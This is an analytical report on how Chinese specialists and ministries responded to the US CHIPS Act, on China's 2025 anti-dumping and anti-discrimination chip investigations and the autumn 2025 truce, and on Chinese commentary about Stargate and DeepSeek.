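In August 2025 the American government moved closer to the method of China's Big Fund by taking a stake in Intel in return for its money. The purchase also supports the reading of the law as industrial policy, because a stake in an American manufacturer doesn't in itself restrict anyone in China.

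Zhu, Zhao, Zhang and Tang all wrote at least two years before the purchase, and nothing they wrote about grants shows how they would have interpreted it. An analyst who shared their views could call the purchase proof that Washington had accepted state capitalism, or the predictable result of Intel's lobbying.

### Whether companies had to choose sides

Sun and Wang wrote that any company considering a chip plant in the United States "has to choose sides" between American money and China's chip sector. They said a firm that builds a plant in China loses its American support, and that recipients must cut ties with Chinese manufacturers and suppliers. A year later, Zhao went further and described the guardrails as a ban on subsidized firms doing business in China.

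These descriptions are much too broad, because the guardrails mainly limit expansion in China and don't ban business there. Ding Ru, who teaches international economic law in Beijing, is more careful in *Implications of guardrail clauses in U.S. CHIPS and Science Act* (2024), separating the restrictions on who may apply from those on expansion in China and on joint research with Chinese organizations.

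Peng has a better argument about Korean and Taiwanese firms. Samsung and SK Hynix, the two big Korean memory makers, earned about 30 percent of their revenue in China, according to Peng, and they have several plants there. If they take American money and can't expand those plants, they may lose ground to competitors that can. The guardrails do create that problem over ten years, though they make firms choose where to grow and don't force them to leave China.

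American export controls put these companies under more pressure than the subsidies did. The controls of October 2022 could have cut off equipment for their Chinese plants, so Washington gave Samsung, TSMC and others a one-year exemption. Zhao reported that the Biden administration intended to extend it, and cited market analysts who took this as a sign that the industry was too integrated to exclude China. In August 2025, however, the Trump administration announced that it would end the open-ended permissions that Samsung and SK Hynix had since received.

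Zhang and Tang apply the idea of choosing sides to governments. They say South Korea first stalled on Chip 4, a proposed grouping with the United States, Japan and Taiwan, then showed interest under American pressure. They argue that if allies refuse to match American export controls, American companies will leave China and allied companies will take their customers. The Act's subsidies play little part in that argument.

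### American costs, workers and output

Peng thought the American program was too small. The $39 billion for factories was spread over five years, while TSMC alone planned to invest $40–44 billion in 2022. Peng also cited an estimate by the consultancy Bain that raising American capacity by 5 to 10 percent would take about $40 billion a year. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, had said that making chips in the United States would cost 50 percent more, so Peng considered a 25 percent tax credit far from enough.

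This treats the subsidy almost as if it alone had to pay for the factories. According to Zhao, Washington planned to cover 5 to 15 percent of a company's capital spending and hoped to attract $200–400 billion of private money. By January 2025, Kim credited the Act with $450 billion in private investment. Some of that would probably have come without the subsidies, an objection that Zhao notes Senator Bernie Sanders and others had raised. Still, a lack of private money was not the program's main problem.

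Zhu made the opposite mistake, overestimating the new capacity. Zhu reasoned that a 25 percent tax credit worth $24 billion implied nearly $100 billion of company investment, and that $37 billion in grants for advanced plants would bring the total to almost $140 billion. At $2 billion for every 10,000 wafers of monthly capacity, that would pay for 700,000 wafers a month within five years. The world's advanced capacity was then 1.22 million wafers a month, so the new American plants would account for 30 to 40 percent of the expanded world capacity.

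Zhu's cost per wafer looks far too low. When TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in 2020, it planned to spend $12 billion for a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month, or $6 billion per 10,000. At that price, $140 billion would pay for about 233,000 wafers a month, a third of Zhu's figure. Zhu may also have counted some money twice, since companies spend their grants on the same factories. The forecast leaves out new plants outside the United States, which would reduce the American share.

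Sun and Wang said that a chip plant usually takes up to a decade to begin operations. TSMC started building in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024. Intel's schedule in Ohio is closer to their estimate. Intel announced its plants there in January 2022 and three years later postponed the first to 2030 or 2031.

The doubts about labor were reasonable. Zhang and Tang reported that a shortage of skilled workers had delayed TSMC's Arizona plant by half a year in 2022, and TSMC gave the same reason for another delay in 2023. The best-known Chinese argument about cost looks exaggerated. Lisa Su, the head of the American chip designer AMD, said in July 2025 that chips from the Arizona plant cost her company between 5 and 20 percent more than those from Taiwan. But that is the price to one customer after subsidies, so it doesn't directly refute Chang's estimate of production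 costs.

When the Government Accountability Office published its 2026 review, the Commerce Department had paid out less than half of the promised awards, which suggests that much of the planned capacity was not yet in place. The phrase "bound to fail" was therefore too strong, and so was Zhu's forecast of a third of the world's advanced capacity by about 2027.

The political predictions had mixed results. Zhu doubted that American politicians would keep the policy going. Song Guoyou, a Fudan specialist on the United States, told the Global Times that Biden's officials were rushing out technology restrictions because they feared their successors wouldn't continue them (Song, 2025, *China to probe US exports of legacy chips*). But Congress increased the chip tax credit under Trump. Zhang and Tang were more accurate when they predicted controls on American investment in Chinese technology and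 new barriers to Chinese chips. Biden ordered the investment controls in August 2023, and the American tariff on Chinese semiconductors rose to 50 percent in January 2025. They also predicted a subsidy race, which Kim later put at $380 billion worldwide.

Peng's claim that the law would speed up China's chip industry is harder to test, because the export controls arrived two months later and probably had a larger effect. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese developers turned to open-source language models much more than American developers did around major American policy events. The difference was greatest around export controls. This is evidence that Chinese developers adapted to American pressure, but it provides little evidence about the effect of the law's factory subsidies.

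### What the specialists told Beijing to do

Zhu wanted more state organization. The recommendations included a new ten-year plan for the industry and national programs for technologies that foreign suppliers could stop selling to China, such as lithography machines (which print circuits onto wafers) and design software.

Wei Shaojun, a Tsinghua University professor who heads the chip-design branch of the CSIA, thought this approach had already failed. Che reported that he told an industry summit in Shenzhen that it was "a strategic mistake to only fill in the gaps," and that the more China tried, the more passive it had become. He wanted China to build on its strengths, including mature-node chips. He also said that none of his contacts had mentioned a plan, reported by Reuters, to spend 1 trillion yuan (about $144 billion) on the industry. Zhang and Tang treated that plan as fact a few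 months later, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming that Chinese experts know their own government's intentions.

Lu was harsher about past policy. China has companies at almost every stage of chip production, but for years they traded with foreigners instead of one another. When a Shanghai firm made the country's first chip-etching machines, mainland manufacturers wouldn't buy them, so the firm had to sell to Taiwan first. State research projects made this worse by trying to match individual foreign technologies. According to Lu, the chip industry received at least as much support as electric vehicles but remained "scattered sand."

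Lu proposes a commission that answers directly to the Communist Party's leadership, like the one that oversaw the atomic bomb. It would coordinate production lines that avoid American equipment at first and eventually use Chinese equipment and materials. Lu would start with 28-nanometer chips, well behind the leading edge, because Chinese suppliers could manage those and would learn enough to attempt 14-nanometer chips next. Wei and Lu both favor mature-node production, but Lu wants it as a step toward advanced chips and a means of retaliation. If Washington blocks advanced chips, Lu writes, China could withhold mature-node chips from American carmakers. Thomas's *Why China Is Winning the Chip War Against the U.S* quotes He Pengyu, who also expects China's growth in traditional chips to bring "strategic autonomy" if it continues.

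Lu would also restrict sales in China by foreign companies that enforce American bans, including the Dutch lithography firm ASML. This proposal departs from the official line, since MOFCOM was calling for open and non-discriminatory trade. It also relies on doubtful figures. Lu says Nvidia gets more than 70 percent of its operating income from China, whereas Zhao, citing the company's finance chief, gives a share of 20 to 25 percent for the relevant products. Lu puts China's share of world chip sales at 34.6 percent, while Peng claims 77.8 percent of the same $555.9 billion. Peng's number seems to come from Chinese import statistics, which include chips that are later exported inside phones and computers.

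For the short term, Zhang and Tang advised working around the export controls. They suggested that foreign suppliers adjust chips to fall just within the American limits, and that Chinese companies rent compute from cloud providers, which the rules didn't then cover. Chinese ministries would be unlikely to suggest either workaround in public. For the longer term, Zhang and Tang recommended chiplets (small chips that a manufacturer combines in one package) and the open chip architecture RISC-V.

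Zhao and several others wanted China to become more self-reliant without closing itself off. Two economists in CSIS's *U.S. Technology Competition with China and China's Countermeasures* advised Beijing to improve relations with American allies and stay open to talks with Washington. China Policy's *re-globalisation in semiconductor industry should emphasise cooperation, not division of labour* reports Wei's similar proposal that China lead a new globalization of the industry, perhaps by letting foreign firms into its large market for AI applications. But at a trade fair in 2025, he warned that separate Chinese and American chip industries were increasingly plausible and that both countries could lose from the split, according to TMTPost's *Two Separate Semiconductor Ecosystems Led by China and the U.S. Respectively*.

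## China's trade complaints of 2025 against American chip subsidies and restrictions

Beijing threatened strong measures over the CHIPS Act in 2022, but then mostly took its complaints to WTO committees, which cannot rule on them. In 2025 it turned to Chinese trade law, under which the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) both investigates and decides complaints.

On 16 January 2025, four days before President Biden left office, MOFCOM announced that Chinese makers of mature-node chips had complained to it about American competitors. According to Global Times' *Chinese chip industry has right to file application* (2025), the firms said that large subsidies from the Biden administration gave American companies an unfair advantage, and that those companies were exporting mature-node chips to China at low prices. The ministry called these concerns reasonable and said the firms had the right to apply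 for trade investigations.

DW's *China to start probing US exports of 'mature chips'* (2025) reported that China would launch an investigation. But MOFCOM had promised only to assess an application if the industry filed one, so its announcement was closer to an invitation to apply than to the start of an investigation.

The CSIA backed the complaint the same day and explicitly linked it to the CHIPS Act. It said the industry wanted both anti-dumping and anti-subsidy investigations, according to Global Times' *China's chip industry group voices firm support* (2025). It also put the law's subsidies, loan guarantees and tax incentives at up to $280 billion, which far overstates the support for chip manufacturing because most of that sum is authorized spending on general science. In 2022, China told the WTO that the law's chip subsidies came to $78 billion.

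The United States had made a similar accusation 24 days earlier. On 23 December 2024, the Office of the US Trade Representative opened an investigation into Chinese mature-node chips under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the office investigate foreign practices it considers unfair and retaliate with tariffs. USTR (2024) alleged that China was using "anticompetitive and non-market means" to dominate the industry. China declined to hold consultations, according to EY's *USTR publishes Notice of Action in Section 301 investigation* (2025).

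The two governments accused each other of distorting the market for older-generation chips. Washington had the stronger evidence that the other side's market power was growing. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026) cites industry estimates that China's share of the market for 28- to 65-nanometer chips rose from 18 percent in 2020 to 31.5 percent in 2023.

### How dumping differs from subsidy

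Dumping means selling a product abroad for less than its fair value, which is usually its price in the exporter's home market. Suppose an American company sells a chip for $1.00 in the United States and $0.80 in China. The dumping margin is the $0.20 difference divided by the export price, or 25 percent. China may then charge an anti-dumping duty of up to 25 percent, which would raise the price of the import to as much as $1.00.

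Now suppose the company charges $0.80 in both countries, and can afford to because the American government gives it a subsidy worth $0.08 a chip. The company isn't dumping by the usual test, since the two prices match. But China may charge a countervailing (anti-subsidy) duty of up to the value of the subsidy, which here is 10 percent of the export price. In both dumping and subsidy cases, investigators must also find that the imports injured domestic producers.

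A company can dump without receiving a subsidy, or the reverse. In its January complaint, the Chinese chip industry combined the two by claiming that American subsidies paid for low prices in China. To prove that, the industry would have had to show how much the subsidies were worth per chip.

### The case against American analog chips

The Jiangsu Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies in a province next to Shanghai, filed a petition on 23 July 2025, according to MLex's *China's Mofcom launches anti-dumping probe into certain US analog IC chips* (2025). China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) opened an anti-dumping investigation on 13 September.

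Analog chips handle real-world signals such as temperature and sound, and manage electrical power. The investigation covers two types made with 40-nanometer or older processes, neither of which is an AI processor. Interface chips carry data between the parts of a device, and gate drivers switch power transistors on and off, for instance in an electric car's motor system.

MOFCOM said that imports of these chips from the United States grew by 37 percent between 2022 and 2024 while their prices fell by 52 percent, which pushed down the prices Chinese producers could charge. If both figures describe the same goods, American suppliers' revenue from selling these chips to China fell by about a third.

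TrendForce's *China Opens Analog Chip Dumping Probe Against TI, Broadcom and Others* (2025) lists Texas Instruments, Analog Devices, Broadcom and Onsemi as the exposed companies and puts the alleged dumping margin at over 300 percent. At that margin, a chip sold for $1 in China would have a fair value of more than $4, and a matching duty would probably drive most of the American chips out of the Chinese market. Applicants have an interest in claiming a high margin, and MOFCOM would normally check the claim against the exporters' sales data.

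Texas Instruments had a lot at stake. Its *Form 10-K* for 2025 attributes about 20 percent of the company's $17.68 billion revenue, or roughly $3.5 billion, to customers based in China. Products shipped into China, including those for foreign companies' factories there, accounted for about half of revenue. A duty would apply only to the interface chips and gate drivers among these products, and only to those made in America.

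According to *商务部双轨反制出击* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), the CSIA advised importers in April 2025 to declare the location of the wafer factory as a chip's origin. A chip that Texas Instruments fabricates in Texas and packages in Malaysia therefore counts as American. This is a problem for onshoring, because a company that moves more of its wafer production to the United States exposes more of its output to Chinese duties.

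Chinese imports of American analog chips were growing fast when Jiangsu's association filed its petition. S&P Global's *Picture This* (2025) reported that they had risen 324.9 percent in a year to a record in July 2025, although they were still small overall.

The evidence on volumes and prices is enough to justify an investigation, but it doesn't show that the CHIPS Act caused prices to fall. The U.S. Commerce Department announced its first award under the law in December 2023. Texas Instruments finalized its award, of up to $1.6 billion for three plants in Texas and Utah, only in December 2024, the last month of the period for which MOFCOM cited prices.

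The tax credit started earlier, but it was also too small to explain a price drop of 52 percent, even combined with the grant. Texas Instruments spent about $24 billion on capital projects between 2016 and 2025. A 35 percent credit on all of that, plus the company's whole grant, would total $10 billion, or $1 billion a year, which is about 7 percent of its analog revenue in 2025. The true figure must be much lower, since the credit covers neither foreign plants nor investment made before the law.

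Other causes are at least as plausible. Texas Instruments has been moving production to larger wafers, and says that an unpackaged chip from a 300-millimeter wafer costs about 40 percent less than one from a 200-millimeter wafer. The chip industry also has regular gluts, when suppliers cut prices to clear their stocks. China may have contributed to the latest one. According to the Congressional Research Service, the world's mature-node capacity grew by 41.6 percent between 2020 and 2023, and over half of the growth was in China.

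CHIPS Act subsidies were the main grievance in January, but by September they were no longer part of the legal case. MOFCOM did not mention subsidies in its September statement on analog chips, and it opened no anti-subsidy case that day, although the industry had wanted one in January. It may have recognized that the subsidy argument was weak. WTO rules would have required it to invite Washington to consultations before opening such a case, which would have given advance warning. An anti-subsidy case would also have drawn attention to China's own support for its chipmakers.

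### Announcement No. 50

The CHIPS Act's limits on business in China did become part of a legal case. On the same Saturday, MOFCOM published Announcement No. 50, which opened an "anti-discrimination" investigation into American measures on integrated circuits. The legal basis is China's Foreign Trade Law, whose Article 7 allows China to respond when another country imposes discriminatory trade prohibitions, restrictions or similar measures on it. MOFCOM can start such a case without a company petition.

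The announcement lists four groups of measures:

1. Tariffs that Washington has imposed since 2018, or will impose, on Chinese goods including chips as a result of Section 301 investigations. "Will impose" is broad enough to include any tariffs from the mature-node inquiry of December 2024.
2. Export controls since 2022 on chips and chipmaking equipment, and limits on the participation of "US persons" in Chinese semiconductor projects. MOFCOM cites the rules of October 2022, October 2023, December 2024 and January 2025, and also objects to notification letters from the American government.
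3. Restrictions under the CHIPS Act and its related rules on the trade and investment that companies and individuals may carry out in certain fields in China.
4. News releases and guidance from May 2025. In these, Washington warned about the use of advanced Chinese computing chips, including Huawei's Ascend AI processors, and about the use of American AI chips to train Chinese models.

A final clause adds any other discriminatory American measure in chip design, manufacturing, packaging, testing, equipment, parts, materials, tools or use. It seems broad enough to cover any American restriction on Chinese chips.

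The third item is the closest Beijing had come to a formal case against the CHIPS Act. MOFCOM's wording is vague, but it almost certainly refers to the act's guardrails. The item doesn't mention the funding for American factories, which is consistent with the ministries' emphasis in 2022.

MOFCOM now presented the guardrails as one part of a larger American policy, placing them between the export controls and the warnings about Ascend. This built on the charge of coordination that China had made at the WTO in 2023.

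MOFCOM's spokesperson said that the American measures amounted to "containment and suppression" of China's development in high-tech fields such as advanced computing chips and AI. The spokesperson didn't directly connect the CHIPS Act with AI, since the statement named only the Section 301 investigations and the export controls. But a reader of both the statement and the announcement would probably see the guardrails as part of an effort to hold back Chinese AI.

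China's 2025 trade complaints treat American policy almost entirely as an effort to contain China. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) demanded an end to discrimination and threatened "corresponding measures," but it did not mention a decisive American lead or a point after which China could not recover.

### Too many old chips and too few new ones

The two cases concern different kinds of harm. In the analog case, American companies allegedly harmed Chinese chipmakers. Investigators have to compare prices, and the remedy is a duty on particular chips. In the anti-discrimination case, the American government allegedly harmed China's technological development in general. Investigators have to compare how Washington treats China with how it treats other countries, and the law doesn't specify the remedy.

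China objected both that American companies were selling it too many cheap analog chips and that Washington wouldn't let them sell it advanced ones. Together, these complaints suggest that Beijing wanted protection in markets where its companies could already compete and access to American chips where they couldn't. The analog complaint fits the industrial-policy reading better because it is a dispute about market share.

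An anti-discrimination case can lead to penalties. Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, argue that the procedure is more than a political gesture and cite a case against Canada. In 2024 Canada announced tariffs of 100 percent on Chinese electric cars and 25 percent on Chinese steel and aluminum. MOFCOM opened an investigation that September and ruled against Canada on 8 March 2025. Twelve days later, China imposed tariffs on Canadian products unrelated to the dispute: 100 percent on rapeseed oil, oil cake and peas, and 25 percent on pork and seafood.

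MOFCOM based its Canadian ruling on three findings: Canada had designed the policy against China, had given Chinese parties too little chance to respond, and had applied the tariffs only to Chinese goods. The guardrails would do badly on the first test because they name China as a country of concern. They might do better on the second, since NIST took companies' comments on its draft rule and changed parts of it. On the third, Washington could point out that the guardrails also cover three other countries, though these matter little to chipmakers.

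The Han Kun lawyers also suggest that the evidence could support a future list of Chinese countermeasures on chips, or help Chinese companies in lawsuits and WTO complaints. Their claim that the European Union and Japan postponed sanctions on China after the Canadian ruling is less convincing, because they cite no evidence for it. Law firms that sell compliance advice have some interest in telling clients that a new procedure matters.

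### What the truce of autumn 2025 settled

American and Chinese negotiators met in Madrid on 14 and 15 September, immediately after MOFCOM opened the cases. The main result was a framework for TikTok's American business, according to CISTEC's *米中協議の概要(8月中旬~9月中旬、マドリッド会合)* (2025). The chip cases continued, and on 22 October MOFCOM sent questionnaires to American exporters and to Chinese producers and importers, according to CCPIT's *Chinese Commerce Ministry distributes questionnaires for anti-dumping probe* (2025).

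Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed on a truce. Two days later, the White House published its version of the terms, *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), which said that China would terminate its investigations of American companies in the chip supply chain, "including its antitrust, anti-monopoly, and anti-dumping investigations." Lowenkron (2025) reported in *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, probes on U.S. chip firms* that the Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

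China did not describe the commitment that way in its own list of outcomes. MOFCOM mentioned a consensus on "the handling of individual cases involving relevant enterprises," without naming the enterprises or saying that it would close any case. In *US says China will drop antitrust probes into US chip companies* (2025), the consultancy Trivium China soon asked whether Beijing was really dropping its chip investigations.

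Even the American version may not cover Announcement No. 50. The White House referred to investigations "targeting U.S. companies," whereas the anti-discrimination case targets the US government's measures. According to the fact sheet, China will also suspend or remove all the non-tariff retaliation it has taken since 4 March 2025. Washington could argue that this includes the anti-discrimination case, but Beijing could answer that an investigation isn't yet retaliation.

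MOFCOM formally suspended other measures. On 5 November it announced that it was suspending an extra duty on American optical fiber introduced two months earlier, as *The Ministry of Commerce announced the suspension of anti-circumvention measures* (2025) reports. Two days later, MOFCOM's *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025) suspended six announcements on export controls until 10 November 2026. Neither chip case was among the suspended measures. A Shenzhen trade agency's digest of 17 November, *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2025), listed China's main steps under the truce, including the suspension of port fees and the resumption of American soybean and log imports, but its headlines didn't mention the chip cases.

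The analog case seems to have continued for at least a few weeks after the summit. The questionnaires were due on 28 November, and Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Commerce closes consultation on anti-dumping investigation* lists no later step.

MOFCOM doesn't appear to have ruled on or formally ended either case by early December 2026. The analog investigation was due to finish by 13 September 2026, but MOFCOM could extend it to 13 March 2027 in special circumstances. The anti-discrimination case's normal three-month term ended on 13 December 2025. MOFCOM could extend that as well, and Announcement No. 50 sets no limit on the extension.

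The truce didn't stop China's anti-dumping work in general. MOFCOM opened a case on pecans from the United States and Mexico on 25 September 2025, twelve days after the analog chip case. In August 2026 it made a preliminary finding of dumping and decided to impose provisional measures, according to People's Daily Online's *China issues preliminary anti-dumping ruling on pecans from Mexico, U.S* (2026). MOFCOM most likely shelved the analog chip case but kept the option of reviving it, which would explain its silence.

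*Texas Instruments sees China EV surge and rising analog prices* (Chen, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Texas Instruments had raised its analog chip prices for the first time in years. MOFCOM's dumping inquiry concerns sales in 2024, so the increase doesn't resolve the original complaint. But Chinese producers probably need less protection when their American competitors are raising prices.

### Were the cases bargaining chips?

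The timing suggests that the cases were connected to the trade talks with Washington. Fortune (2025) reported that MOFCOM opened both cases the day before the Madrid talks and shortly after Washington added 23 Chinese companies to its export blacklist. MOFCOM sent out the questionnaires in the analog chip case just before the next round of talks, in Kuala Lumpur.

MOFCOM's own explanation of the analog case also suggests that the case was partly retaliation. The spokesperson accused Washington of abusing export controls to suppress Chinese chips and AI before discussing the price of interface chips and gate drivers. American export controls have no bearing on whether Texas Instruments sold chips below their fair value.

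On the other hand, the industry had complained in January, and Jiangsu's association filed its petition seven weeks before the blacklisting. Chinese rules give MOFCOM 60 days to decide whether to accept an anti-dumping petition, and the ministry took 52. Chinese producers also stood to gain from the case whatever the negotiators did. Zuo, in *Why China launched anti-dumping probe into US chips*, cited analysts who thought the case could force foreign companies to give up market share and lead to a wave of domestic sourcing. A car company that fears a large duty next year may start testing Chinese gate drivers now, even if the duty is never imposed.

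The 60-day limit doesn't fully explain the date, because it ran until 21 September and MOFCOM could have waited until after the Madrid talks. The analog case probably began as a real commercial grievance, and the ministry likely chose the date for diplomatic effect. The anti-discrimination case seems more like something intended from the start as leverage in negotiations. It needed no petition, its list covered nearly everything that China wanted Washington to remove, and it invited the American government to request consultations within 30 days.

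The accusation of containment may still have been sincere, since a government can bargain over something it resents. But the cases are weak evidence of how strongly Beijing felt, because opening an investigation had few drawbacks for China. If it had imposed duties, Chinese manufacturers would have paid more for parts, and Washington might have retaliated.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Trade Relations* (2026) describes a pattern in which American officials sought to delay Chinese measures by delaying American ones. USTR's decision on mature-node chips fits this pattern. On 23 December 2025 it concluded that China's conduct in the chip industry justified tariffs, but it set the initial rate at zero until June 2027. EY thought the delay was meant to protect the truce. Beijing had opened its own cases and apparently postponed ruling on them.

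## Chinese reactions to the Stargate announcement of January 2025

President Trump presented Stargate at the White House five days after MOFCOM invited Chinese chipmakers to file complaints about American subsidies. The $500 billion plan had none of the conditions on building in China that Beijing had attacked in the CHIPS Act, and Congress had appropriated no money for it, so China's ministries had little to object to under trade rules. Most of the Chinese reaction came instead from newspapers, analysts and investors, many of whom doubted that the money existed.

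### A window of three to five years

Global Times' *US' $500 billion AI infrastructure investment to intensify global competition* (2025) appeared on 23 January and quoted two Chinese experts at length. Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, said that Washington knew China was catching up and saw a "window of opportunity" of three to five years to dominate the world market and widen its lead in AI. He said that one ultimate purpose was to spread American AI abroad and establish "a monopolistic influence in global standard-setting."

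Tian's account differs from the breakout reading, although its limited window and widening gap sound similar. In his account, the United States has the limited window and must hurry because Chinese companies are gaining on it. Nothing he said implies that China will lose its chance after three to five years. He expected intense competition to be a "normal thing" for the next few years, and he did not mention military power or superintelligence.

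Tian's point about standards comes closest to describing a permanent lead. If developers around the world build their products on American chips and software, switching becomes expensive, and the advantage can outlast the technical lead that produced it. But that advantage is still commercial, and companies do lose such positions. His remarks fit the industrial-policy reading better than the breakout reading, although he thought Washington wanted most of the world market, not just more factories at home.

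The other expert, Wang Peng, a researcher at Beijing's municipal social sciences academy, said that the Trump administration might continue its "unreasonable crackdown" on Chinese AI companies and that the United States wanted to contain China to preserve its lead. As an example, the newspaper cited a rule the outgoing Biden administration had issued the previous week, rather than Stargate itself. The rule was meant to keep advanced AI chips out of China.

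Wang Peng also thought that Washington needed China's cooperation on AI governance and security. This was optimistic, since Trump had just revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI risks, as the same article reported. At the Paris AI summit in February, the United States declined to sign the declaration that China signed.

### The ministries' silence

China's Foreign Ministry held a regular briefing the day after the White House event. The transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on January 22, 2025*, covers tariffs, the Panama Canal and TikTok, but not Stargate. A Bloomberg reporter asked about Larry Ellison of Oracle, who had stood beside Trump at the announcement, but only as a possible buyer of TikTok.

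Stargate is also missing from the ministry's transcripts for 23, 24 and 27 January. The briefings then stopped for the Spring Festival holiday, and the subject did not come up when they resumed on 5 February, or on 6 and 7 February. In China's Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Holds Regular Press Conference (January 23, 2025)* (2025), the spokesperson took questions about American tariffs and TikTok, but Stargate did not come up.

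No reporter asks about Stargate in these transcripts, so the ministries never refuse to answer. The official transcripts sometimes leave out questions, so a reporter may have asked. But Chinese state media reporters often ask questions that let the Foreign Ministry say something it wants to say. On 23 January a Beijing Daily reporter asked about the American withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement, and Mao replied with a long statement on China's green industry. The ministry could have commented on Stargate in the same way if it had wanted to.

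Spokespeople for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs did discuss AI during this period. On 6 February a South Korean reporter asked about foreign governments blocking the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, and Guo Jiakun objected to "moves to overstretch the concept of national security." The next day Lin Jian talked about China's hopes for global AI governance. A week before the Stargate announcement, Guo had also accused Washington of "abusing export controls to maliciously suppress China," according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on January 14, 2025* (2025).

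The simplest explanation for Beijing's silence on Stargate in early 2025 is that the project did not restrict Chinese companies. The silence is consistent with Wang Wenbin's 2022 statement that how the United States develops itself is its own business. Beijing also had a more urgent concern, the new administration's threat to impose a 10 percent tariff from 1 February.

Beijing sometimes protests against American projects on American soil. In May 2025 the Foreign Ministry urged Washington to give up Golden Dome, a planned missile shield over the United States, and said it had a "strong offensive nature," according to Xinhua's *China urges US to abandon 'Golden Dome' for global strategic stability* (2025). Chinese diplomats could have used similar language to call Stargate a bid for strategic dominance.

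The comparison is imperfect because missile defense has been a subject of arms control for decades, and diplomats know the arguments. Officials may also have been worried without saying so. Still, the official record from these weeks contains no evidence for the breakout reading.

### Doubts about the money

The Chinese edition of the Global Times was more skeptical than the English one. Ni (2025), in *松绑人工智能监管,面临多个现实挑战,特朗普公布5000亿美元AI投资计划*, surveyed American press reports that questioned the plan. Bloomberg had pointed out that SoftBank held 3.8 trillion yen in cash and equivalents at the end of September 2024. That is about $24 billion, roughly a quarter of the $100 billion the partners said they would invest immediately.

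Ni also repeated CNN's comparison with Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer. In 2017 Foxconn and Trump announced a $10 billion factory in Wisconsin that would employ 13,000 people. By 2021 the company had cut its commitment to $672 million and fewer than 1,500 jobs. *马斯克公开质疑特朗普5000亿美元“星际之门”AI投资项目* (Yan, 2025) relayed Elon Musk's claim that the backers didn't have the money and that SoftBank had secured less than $10 billion, along with Sam Altman's denial.

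In 2022, English-language articles by Chinese experts were more dismissive of the CHIPS Act than articles in Chinese journals were. Coverage of Stargate reversed this pattern, at least in this one newspaper. Its English article stressed American ambition, while its Chinese-language coverage gave reasons the plan might fail. But most of these doubts came from American or Japanese sources, so the reports are better evidence of what Chinese editors chose to pass on than of what Chinese experts had concluded.

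Ni quotes one Chinese analyst, Chen Xing of Caitong Securities, who says that Trump's technology policy in his first term concentrated first on domestic development, then on sanctions against foreigners, and then on particular industries. If he follows the same order again, Stargate could be a prelude to containment. In April 2025 the Trump administration did restrict sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, but it reversed that decision in July.

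Chinese investors and engineers had their own doubts. According to *A High Level Closed-Door Session Discussing DeepSeek* (Cosmia Nebula, 2025), Li Guangmi, the founder of the Chinese firm Shixiang, organized a private discussion on 26 January among dozens of AI researchers, investors and practitioners. The participants then published a summary without attributing remarks to individuals. This summary is probably a better guide to expert opinion than quotations in the Global Times, because the participants were talking mainly to one another.

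Geopolitechs' *An Informative Closed-Door Discussion on DeepSeek*, an English version of the discussion summary, reports that participants thought Stargate would struggle to reach $500 billion. They reasoned that SoftBank might not have enough cash and might need to borrow against its assets, that OpenAI wasn't rich either, and that most of the other partners were contributing technology. Some suspected that OpenAI needed the $500 billion story as a lifeline. The summary does not mention MGX, the Emirati fund among the first equity investors, which is a significant omission because MGX was one of the few partners likely to contribute mainly money.

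Zhu Shuai (2025) made a milder case in *美国能否打开“星际之门”存在变数*, an op-ed on Huanqiu, the Chinese-language website of the Global Times. Zhu called the project a "gamble" (豪赌) and questioned whether the full $500 billion would materialize. But Zhu took the plan seriously, arguing that the partners had relevant experience, the government would ease regulation, and demand for compute would "only continue to grow." Zhu also warned that Stargate could intensify global competition and even lead to a technology blockade. The op-ed therefore shares the boom reading's doubts about financing but not its doubts about demand.

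A few months later, reports that Stargate was struggling to raise money prompted another Huanqiu op-ed, *“星际之门”困局需合作才能解* (Li Zheng, 2025). Li blamed Trump's tariffs, saying they raised the cost of building data centers by 5 to 15 percent, mostly by making steel and aluminum more expensive. Li added that uncertainty about future tariffs made financing harder and that other countries might retaliate against American technology companies.

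The tariffs were probably only part of the problem. An increase of 5 to 15 percent is small next to the gap between the cash SoftBank had and the amount it had promised, and Li Zheng acknowledged that Washington had exempted some semiconductors. The argument was also convenient for Beijing, which was in a tariff war with Washington that spring.

Li Zheng was more original in contrasting Stargate with the Manhattan Project, to which some people had compared it. The wartime project did not have to earn anything, whereas Stargate needs paying customers, including foreign ones. Li added that nuclear and space programs had clearer goals and technical routes than AI has, so greater scale would not necessarily secure the lead in AI. Li thus comes close to rejecting the breakout reading. Someone who believes that compute leads to superintelligence would answer that one success could make revenue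 irrelevant, a possibility that Li's contrast leaves out.

### DeepSeek and the case for huge data centers

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab that grew out of a hedge fund, released its R1 model on 20 January, the day before the Stargate announcement. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model with o1 a few months earlier. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT by 27 January. Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent that day. Zhu Shuai observed that discussion of Stargate suddenly cooled.

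R1 seemed to show that a lab could come close to the best American models with much less compute. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which has 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) but uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text. DeepSeek also did much of the calculation with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the 16-bit numbers that American labs commonly used. It estimated that V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments.

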